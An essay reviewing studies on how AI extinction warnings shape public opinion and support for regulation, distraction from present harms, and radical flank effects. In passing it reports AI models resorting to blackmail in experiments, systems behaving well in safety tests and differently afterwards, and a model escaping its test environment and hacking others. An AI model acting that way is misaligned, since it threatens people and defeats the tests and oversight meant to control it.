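The op-ed raised people's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item did. The Existential Risk Observatory also measured concern about that risk on a scale from 0 to 10.

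| Item | Rise in average extinction estimate (points) | Rise in average concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky's op-ed | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | 8 | 0.7 |
| TIME, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | 4 | 0.9 |

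The TIME op-ed raised the average extinction estimate by seven points more than the other TIME article. Trust in the magazine can't easily explain the difference, since both articles appeared there. But the groups were so small that a few readers could account for it. Five readers out of 50 who each raised their estimate by 70 points would produce the whole gap. The two articles also raised concern by the same amount.

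Readers' estimates of the risk rose at least as much after the op-ed as after calmer items. If most readers had found the op-ed ridiculous, their estimates should have stayed the same or fallen. This is good evidence against the idea that a hardline message discredits the whole subject with anyone who reads it, at least among people who volunteer for online studies.

The Existential Risk Observatory measured support for only one policy, a pause. In *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, it asked participants whether AI laboratories should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. Averaged over the surveys, the share answering "yes" rose from 24 to 39 per cent. Support for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly rose from 22 to 35 per cent. With about 300 participants, these changes are too large to be due to chance.

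Support for a pause was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, not the op-ed, with 54 per cent of each audience saying "yes" to a laboratory pause. Russell and Marcus had both argued for exactly the kind of pause the Observatory asked about, while Yudkowsky had called six months too little. Some of his readers may have been more willing to accept the danger than the remedy. The difference could also be chance, since the margin of error for a sample of 50 people is about 14 points.

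The Observatory also asked how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a temporary pause, from 0 (definitely not) to 10 (certain). CNN's viewers and readers of Yudkowsky's op-ed had the largest average increase, 1.5 points. But the scale doesn't measure which way people would vote, so someone determined to vote against a pause would score as highly as someone determined to vote for one.

The share saying "yes" to a laboratory pause generally rose after people saw media coverage, but it fell among those who saw Fox News coverage. Only 55 to 62 per cent of those participants had some trust in the channel, compared with more than 80 per cent for TIME, CNN, CNBC and The Economist. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more influence, which fits the credibility step, but the items differed in content as well as source. The volunteers came from Prolific, and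 a critic pointed out to the Observatory that 74 per cent of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative sample might have trusted Fox News more and TIME less.

Tests run before the op-ed existed gave similar results for beliefs about risk. In ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch participants, the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* found that the average estimate of extinction risk rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent after people read or watched an item. Support for government involvement in regulating AI was widespread among people whose awareness had risen. This is weak evidence of the items' effect on policy views, because most Americans already favoured regulation.

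The same round shows a problem with before-and-after tests. The Observatory counted an item as effective for anyone who ranked AI higher among the causes of extinction after seeing it, and as having no effect on anyone who ranked AI lower. By this measure, awareness rose in 40 per cent of people on average. But if people's rankings vary a little each time they give them, some of the rises will be noise, and the measure doesn't subtract the falls. The average extinction estimate avoids this problem because it includes both rises and falls.

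### Doubts about safety testing

A more recent study suggests how frightening material could hurt one moderate policy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave 100 of their participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on the dangers of AI, and kept the 97 who passed a reading test.

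The excerpts came from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. They totalled seven or eight pages. They described AI systems going rogue and called for "immediate, proactive measures", but did not demand a halt or say extinction was likely.

After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. The data on testing were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not (a Bayes factor of about 37). The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, which is surprising given how much of it dealt with that subject.

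The finding on testing could matter a great deal to moderates, who want governments to require it. The packet gave readers a reason to doubt safety tests by warning that an AI system might behave well during one and differently afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars cheated on emissions tests. Readers who accept this might want tougher tests, or might decide that mandatory testing is a waste of time. Hou and colleagues did not ask about regulation or a pause, so their data can't show which reaction is more common.

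The drop in confidence may also have a simpler explanation, because the questions changed. Before reading the packet, people answered questions about whether testing could eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and prevent harm to people. Afterwards they answered questions about misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes, and they may simply think testing is worse at preventing those problems. The other 718 people in the study answered the same two sets of questions after reading neutral articles. They would have been a useful comparison, but the team tested the effect of the Doomsday packet using only the people who read it.

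The team chose risk-focused articles partly because of an earlier framing experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, which did ask about regulation. Its researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. A control group read only a short definition of AI, while others also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either its benefits or its risks. On a seven-point scale, readers of the article on risks rated federal regulation of AI 0.21 points more important than the control group did.

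The negative article lowered readers' expectations of what AI would do to jobs, health care, education and other parts of life by 0.80 points on a similar scale, nearly four times the size of that gain. It also raised agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. This is close to the reasoning behind testing before release, though the standard is much stricter than any regulator could apply.

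The article covered surveillance, medical mistakes by machines and children who no longer learn to write, but not extinction. The experiment therefore shows that bad news about AI can increase support for regulation, but not that extinction warnings do. A single sentence of warning may have little effect in any case. Bingaman and colleagues found in 2021 that 55 per cent of people supported developing AI after reading that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", compared with 58 per cent of those who read no such message.

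### An audience that chose to come

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a message similar to the op-ed's on a live audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In March 2026 he summarised the book's argument at Harvard University in about 13 minutes, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. The audience answered the same questions before and after the event.

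Among the 89 people whose answers the authors could match, the mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40 to 60 per cent) to the middle of the next (60 to 80 per cent). Fifty-four of the 89 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

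Newcomers moved the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Newcomers probably know about as much as most of the public, but they had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Before it began, 93 per cent of the matched group agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent in a national poll in July 2023.

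The event shows that a hardline speaker can persuade interested people even when someone raises objections. The survey had no question about regulation or a pause, so we don't know what they then wanted governments to do. Respondents were also told to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Someone who put the risk at 70 per cent on that assumption could believe either that good regulation would nearly eliminate it or that no regulation would help.

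### How far the results carry

Only two of the five tests combined a control group with a question about ordinary regulation, and neither used a maximalist text.

| What people read or heard | Results compared with a control group | Question on regulation short of a pause | Question on a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger's fear article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mock article on AI's risks | Yes | Yes | No |
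| Yudkowsky's op-ed | No | No | Yes |
| Doomsday packet | No | No | No |
| Soares's talk at Harvard | No | No | No |

Without a control group, it is hard to tell whether a text persuaded people or they gave the answer they thought the researcher wanted. People who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming article can easily guess what that answer is. The risk is greater when researchers ask people to describe their own change of mind. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 56 per cent of people who read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that, across all the materials in the pilot, 80 per cent of 100 participants became more supportive to some degree. These figures are much larger than the effect in the *Science Communication* experiment, which compared separate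 groups.

This kind of guessing could also have affected Roniger's results, since people who had read about AI risk knew what the study was about and the control group had fewer clues. It is a less convincing explanation for the differences among her articles, because readers who only wanted to please her would probably have backed both policies more strongly after the most alarming article. Instead, the fear article produced the most support for a pause but not for an agency.

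All these studies measured opinions soon after people read or heard the message. The Existential Risk Observatory did not test how long its effects lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. At that rate, its 15-point gain in support for a pause would shrink to seven or eight points. Awareness in its repeated surveys barely changed in the year after April 2023, as one would expect if effects fade or if few people read such articles.

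Outside a study, people also hear from critics of the warnings. Estimates rose at Harvard despite Kestin's objections, but he was there to moderate a discussion, not to win an argument. Adding the critics' case had also made little difference in YouGov's small wording test. None of the experiments exposed people to a warning followed by days of other people mocking or defending it, which is what many Americans encountered.

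Experiments also include people who would never choose to read the texts. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 and discarded the answers of anyone who failed the reading test. Online, people who dislike a headline skip the article. Those who do read it may be easier to persuade, but many will already agree with it, so their views can't shift much. The average effect in a paid sample could therefore overstate or understate the effect on an op-ed's actual readers. Larger samples don't solve this problem. Political scientists at the University of Zurich recruited more than 10,000 people to test whether catastrophic headlines distract from present harms, but they also chose what each participant would see.

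The biggest gap in this evidence concerns the texts of the warnings. In focus groups held in July and August 2026, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each moment of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that a warning about catastrophe could win support for safety guardrails from both conservatives and liberals. The successful message began with familiar problems such as jobs and privacy, then described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophes.

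Yudkowsky asked his readers to accept far more, including the case for airstrikes as well as a worldwide halt. The Observatory's volunteers read his full argument before answering. None of these experiments tested the airstrike line on its own, although some people saw only that line.

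## How extinction warnings compete with worries about jobs, children and bias

Most people hear extinction warnings alongside news of layoffs, biased software and teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The warnings could compete with these subjects in two ways. They could make people less concerned about the harms AI already does, and so less supportive of rules against those harms. Or they could motivate people less than other messages do, in which case campaigners who rely on them waste their opportunities.

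Commentators often treat failing to persuade people about extinction and distracting them from other AI harms as the same problem, but either can happen without the other. A weak slogan about extinction needn't make anyone care less about bias, while a persuasive one might.

### The distraction hypothesis

The best-known statement of the first worry is *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand that hides the real problems. They also thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. If they were right, hardline messages hurt moderate regulation even when readers believe them.

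The argument that extinction warnings crowd out other concerns about AI depends on attention being limited. Newspapers have limited space, legislatures have limited time for hearings, and foundations have limited money. But extra attention to extinction could come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI, and someone who starts to worry about one danger of a technology may also look harder at its others. The warnings could plausibly either crowd out other concerns about AI or draw attention to them, and in 2023 people on both sides made their claims without much evidence.

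The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied to the editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while some of its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggested, as a very crude upper limit, that a technology that might kill everyone should be no riskier than commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He saw no reason to choose between present and future harms, since regulators will have to deal with both.

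Price makes a good case for taking extinction seriously even if it is unlikely. His argument doesn't settle whether talking about extinction distracts people, because a subject can deserve attention and still take it from something else. He acknowledged that time and money are finite.

### Catastrophic headlines and concern about present harms

The University of Zurich experiments mentioned earlier tested the distraction hypothesis directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies with 10,800 participants in total, all recruited through Prolific between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

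One group of participants read five headlines about existential threats, a second read five about present dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Each headline came with a short opening text. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not differ between groups.

Afterwards, people rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI could cause the outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. If the distraction hypothesis is right, readers of the existential headlines should give immediate risks lower ratings than the control group does.

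The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough to produce three or four false positives by chance. So they reported each p-value (the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect) with and without adjustment for the number of tests.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
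| AI is capable of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| AI is capable of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI is capable of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likely within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likely within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Significant if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
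| Significant if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero after adjustment. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, and both increases remained distinguishable from zero after adjustment.

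The exception is Study 2, in which readers of the existential headlines thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but it is still evidence, nearly as strong as 0.049 would have been. Perhaps biased software seems less important to someone who has just read about human extinction. The same readers rated present harms as more likely, though, so even this study isn't clear evidence that extinction warnings distract people from present harms.

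Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise instead. Its p-value can be turned back into a margin of error. A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.11 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.145. The 95 per cent range is then:

0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.145) ≈ −0.17 to +0.39

A drop of 0.42 points is well outside that range, but a drop of 0.1 points is not. The second and third studies also differed in design. Each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while everyone in Study 3 rated all of them. Only Study 2 included Britons. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

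In every group of Study 3, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, but hardly anyone can believe that human extinction is about as significant as biased software. Most people probably rate anything bad as "significant", which leaves little room on a ten-point scale for something far worse.

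Rating scales have a more serious limitation as a test of distraction, because people can give every harm nine out of ten without having to choose between them. *Nature*'s editors were worried about public debate and political effort, which are limited. The experiments show that catastrophic headlines don't make people much less concerned about present harms, but a legislator could remain just as worried about bias and still devote the week's only hearing to extinction.

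Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI governance and policies, support for a petition for responsible AI development, and whether people signed one. The main article gives results only for the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, so readers can't tell from it whether catastrophic headlines raised or lowered support for regulation.

### Where political attention and money went in 2023

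Judging by most of the public record from 2023, extinction warnings do not seem to have drawn political effort away from present harms after that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

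Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, warned in October 2023 that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislators' attention. When the executive order came out, she called it "quite comprehensive".

The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with present harms. That division may be sensible, since extinction is necessarily a global problem, but it meant that the discussion of risk at a prominent event was mostly about the more speculative dangers.

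Funders also kept giving money to groups that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). On 1 November that year, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's effects on society. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities from before the warnings.

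These facts show that attention to present harms did not collapse, but it may still have grown less than it would have without the warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper ran 20 stories a month about AI before the warnings, all on present harms. Afterwards it runs 50, of which 30 are on present harms and 20 on extinction. Present harms have fallen from 100 to 60 per cent of the coverage, although the number of stories about them has risen by half. If ChatGPT alone would have led the paper to run 40 stories on present harms, the warnings displaced ten; if it would have led to only 25, the warnings added five.

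More recent polling shows at least that people still worry about everyday harms after several years of extinction warnings. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic impact and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

### Which messages people say would move them

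The second question is whether campaigners would do better to talk about something other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that they would. The lead author works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to rank AI higher among its concerns, and the team tested messages with the campaign agency Blue State.

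They used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), which forces people to make trade-offs that rating scales let them avoid. People see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times they saw it.

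Suppose that 100 people see the same four messages, with invented results.

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | (40 − 10) / 100 = +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | (30 − 15) / 100 = +0.15 |
| Weapons | 18 | 30 | (18 − 30) / 100 = −0.12 |
| Extinction | 12 | 45 | (12 − 45) / 100 = −0.33 |

The scores add up to zero, as they always do when people see every message equally often, because each "most compelling" choice comes with a "least compelling" one. A negative score therefore means that people preferred the other messages on the list, not that the message put them off. Even if all four messages were excellent, some would still score below zero.

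The real test took place on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans and used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions about which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each question included four randomly chosen messages, so each person saw every message between three and four times on average.

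Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and those about existential risk had the lowest average.

The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme in all demographic groups. In the detailed results, however, it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

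Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could drag down the average. This happened with mental health, where people disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. Extinction might also have done better with different messages, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

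The British group Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, reached a similar result by another method. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to split Americans and Britons into groups, present them with different AI harms, and measure both their intentions and actions such as signing a petition. The British trial, in March 2026, had 3,467 participants. On its index of willingness to act, harm to the environment scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of any harm.

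Extinction came last in both the American and British tests, which used different methods, so its low rank is unlikely to be an accident of one questionnaire. The other worries ranked less consistently. Jobs came first in the American test but got a middling score in the British one, which, unlike the American test, included the environment as an option.

### Why extinction might motivate people less

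Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress unrealistic, and they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. The team acknowledges that it inferred all three from research on other subjects and has no direct experimental evidence for them about AI.

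The first explanation fits the team's results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death as much as runaway AI does, yet messages about them ranked higher. Messages about children ranked higher still, and participants in the team's focus groups kept bringing up the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. People don't seem to avoid the subject of death when they can picture how it happens.

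The third explanation, personal relevance, is more convincing. It also fits the finding in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* that stories about one identifiable victim raise more concern than stories about large numbers. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they count as a success in influencing public opinion. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983 because everyone knew about Hiroshima and many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

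If extinction ranks low because it seems abstract, events could change its rank. The American test took place in October 2025, before the rogue AI agents of summer 2026 gave people a real example of AI systems escaping human control. The successful catastrophe message in the 2026 dial tests described one of those incidents before discussing the future.

### What a low rank leaves open

A message that ranks last may still raise support for regulation compared with saying nothing. The invented figures below show the share of people who support mandatory testing after hearing each message, in two scenarios. In both, people find a message more compelling the more it raises their support.

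| What people hear | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Jobs message | 72% | 66% |
| Children message | 70% | 64% |
| Extinction message | 65% | 55% |

MaxDiff would rank jobs first, children second and extinction last in both worlds, even though the extinction message raises support among moderates by five points in World A and lowers it by five in World B. The ranking can't distinguish the two worlds because "no message" was never one of the options. Experiments with a control group can, and Roniger's, described earlier, found that her frightening article raised support for an agency.

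As with Roniger's articles, the right comparison depends on the alternative. If a campaign can run only one advertisement and chooses extinction over jobs, it gives up seven points in World A. But if Yudkowsky would otherwise have stayed silent, we can't tell whether his op-ed did harm from its rank below other people's messages.

The American test also measured how people expected to be moved, not what policy they would then support. Someone stirred by a message about children might sign a petition for age limits on chatbots and have no opinion about testing the most powerful models. People also don't always predict their own behaviour well. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people care deeply about losing their jobs but rarely connect this with politics, and often see retraining as their own responsibility. The theme that ranked first may therefore produce less political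 action than its score suggests.

The team bases its argument for concrete messages on both the ranking and its earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. In that survey, 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs, but AI itself ranked low among the problems people thought important. Politicians have little reason to act on opinions that voters hold weakly. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), writing from the side of those who fear catastrophe, likewise argues that large majorities want AI developed more carefully but do not yet see the issue as extremely important.

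Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google searches, which they call illustrative but limited, as evidence that extinction warnings haven't raised the subject's salience. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered Adam Raine's suicide. Search data is some evidence of what makes people curious, but a poor guide to what they support. Polls in 2023 already found majorities for a federal agency, when almost nobody was searching for "AI regulation".

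They propose winning public support by campaigning on everyday harms, then using it to pass rules that also cover catastrophic ones. A law prompted by concern about chatbots and suicide could require safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, which is close to the moderates' list. They acknowledge that legislators could stop at parental controls and that opponents could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. They also suggest that a popular movement built around catastrophic risk could be "counterproductive", but their message test compared messages only with one another, so it provides no data on that.

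### Objections to the comparison with nuclear war

People may reject an extinction warning without finding it ridiculous. In a national survey by Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and 26 per cent disagreed. For a later study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the group put the statement to 1,101 new participants and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed.

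| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many of those who put other priorities first objected to the comparison with nuclear war. One person wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Others thought of climate change, which the sentence doesn't mention. These people were weighing the warning against war and climate change rather than against bias or other harms done by AI. Among younger people, 43 per cent said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 28 per cent of older people.

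The comparison was meant to convey how serious the risk is, and it may do that for many readers. It also prompts them to judge AI against the most frightening things they know. Someone who thinks AI is a real but smaller danger has to disagree with the sentence, even if they might support safety standards. One participant who rejected the extinction risk added that AI "should be carefully used and monitored". Rethink Priorities suggests such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but notes that its data don't show the comparison made anyone less worried about AI.

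Only about ten of the 342 dismissed the warning as science fiction, fewer than 1 per cent of everyone surveyed. If talk of extinction mainly made people think of cranks and killer robots, more of them would presumably have mentioned it. But the warning was a short, sober sentence that gave no estimate of how likely extinction is. People might have responded differently to a more extreme message, such as a demand for airstrikes.

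These explanations may be unreliable, because respondents may not know why they disagreed and may have supplied a respectable reason afterwards. The sample was also not weighted to match the population. The answers date from 2023, when one person was reassured that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation. The belief that AI is not a threat yet has probably become less common since then, as AI agents have begun to do the work of skilled professionals and to break into computer systems.

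### When present harms raise support for a halt

Bad news about what AI does now can also raise support for the drastic demands that people associate with extinction warnings.

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, divided 1,985 Americans into four groups and gave three of them information about how political campaigns use AI, none of it about extinction. One group read about deception, such as deepfakes, fake grassroots messages and robocalls that impersonate candidates. Two others read about more ordinary uses, in running a campaign or reaching voters, and the control group read nothing.

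The researchers then asked whether, for the time being, developers should immediately stop building and training powerful AI systems and everyone should stop using them. This goes further than Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed in one respect, since he wanted to end large training runs rather than the use of existing products. In the control group, 29 per cent agreed, compared with 38 per cent of those who had read about deception.

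With about 497 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the nine-point rise could be from about 3 to 15 points and is very unlikely to be zero. Readers of the deception text also became more supportive of stricter oversight of AI in elections and of putting safety ahead of innovation.

In a second experiment, some of the 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents taking part read that candidates of one party had used AI to deceive. Support for a halt rose significantly among Democrats, whichever party they had read about. In the control group, which was not given this information, 39 per cent of Republicans favoured a halt, compared with 28 per cent of Democrats. Readers disapproved of the deception but did not think less of the party responsible.

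Warnings about present harms can also build support for ordinary rules. In an online experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. Similarly, in the *Science Communication* experiment, an article about surveillance and medical mistakes made people think federal regulation was more important.

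These results weaken the case that hardline and everyday messages compete for a fixed amount of public concern. They also complicate the advice to win support for moderate rules by talking about concrete harms, because some of the people persuaded by such messages will want a halt instead. Jungherr and colleagues fear that anger about deepfakes could lead to sweeping bans that block useful technology, and they prefer rules aimed at specific harmful uses.

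## Whether a demand for a ban makes safety standards look reasonable

A demand to halt AI development could help advocates of modest regulation even if most people reject it, because mandatory testing may seem mild by comparison. Some supporters of a pause count on this. Researchers have studied the idea for decades in campaigns for civil rights, animals and the climate, but they have hardly begun to test whether it applies to AI policy.

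### Contrast and guilt by association

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. The term "radical flank effect" comes from Haines's 1984 study of American civil rights groups, summarised in Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*. Haines argued that the presence of more radical Black organisations in the 1960s, among which he counted Martin Luther King's, led white donors to give more to moderate ones.

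A radical group could help a moderate one by contrast. People judge a group partly by what they compare it with, so campaigners who march seem more reasonable beside campaigners who smash windows. Observers then find it easier to identify with the marchers, and people tend to support groups they identify with. A radical group could also hurt a moderate one through guilt by association, if observers see them as one movement and think worse of the marchers because of the broken windows.

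History alone can't easily show which effect is stronger. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out that activists may turn to extreme tactics because a moderate rival is winning all the attention. The moderates' success would then have caused the radicalism, though it would look like the reverse.

Studies of real protests have also had mixed results, according to the review in *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024). In 2020, conservatives who lived near a mix of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests were more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals. But environmental sabotage was associated with fewer votes for the Green Party in the surrounding area.

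### Radical tactics and radical demands

To test for cause and effect, Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 Americans in total. Each person first read about an activist group that had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating and using animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The climate experiment had 1,656 participants. The group in it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its radical members damaged company property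 and threw stones at employees' cars.

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. These gains are small but unlikely to be due to chance. People also saw the moderate group's tactics as less radical and identified with the group more, as they should if contrast explains the gains.

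A radical agenda had no detectable overall effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more from what activists do than from what they say they want. This matters for AI because Yudkowsky made his radical demand in a magazine article, which is a conventional tactic.

The version closest to his op-ed has a group with a radical demand and peaceful tactics. Average support for the moderate group after each version was as follows.

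| Demand of the first group | Tactics of the first group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When tactics were peaceful, a radical demand went with a rise of 0.22 points in the animal rights experiment and 1.8 points in the climate experiment. If the four groups were about the same size, the margins of error on those differences are roughly 0.28 and 3.8 points. Neither rise is distinguishable from zero, though the climate data are also compatible with a gain of five points. The experiments therefore give no good reason to expect a radical demand to help, but they don't rule out a benefit.

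Other experiments suggest that an extreme demand can make a moderate one more appealing by contrast. In ordinary American policy debates, voters have rated a mainstream proposal as more centrist, and supported it more, after seeing an extreme one on the same side. These experiments are closer to the AI case in one way, since moderates on AI want to pass rules rather than recruit members for an organisation.

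Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour contrast, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. After a longer gap, people might remember only that animal rights activists throw blood at trucks. In AI the gap has lasted years, since the op-ed appeared in March 2023 and voters and legislators were still considering testing bills in 2026.

### A week of motorway blockades

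Social Change Lab looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had the polling company YouGov interview people just before and just after the campaign, and 1,415 people answered both times. The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth, an established environmental charity.

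People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab calls this a clear positive effect. The same people were interviewed twice, so fixed traits such as age can't explain a change. But people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the blockades, and those who heard most about them may also have followed other climate news more closely, including coverage of COP27, the United Nations climate conference that opened the day before the blockades began.

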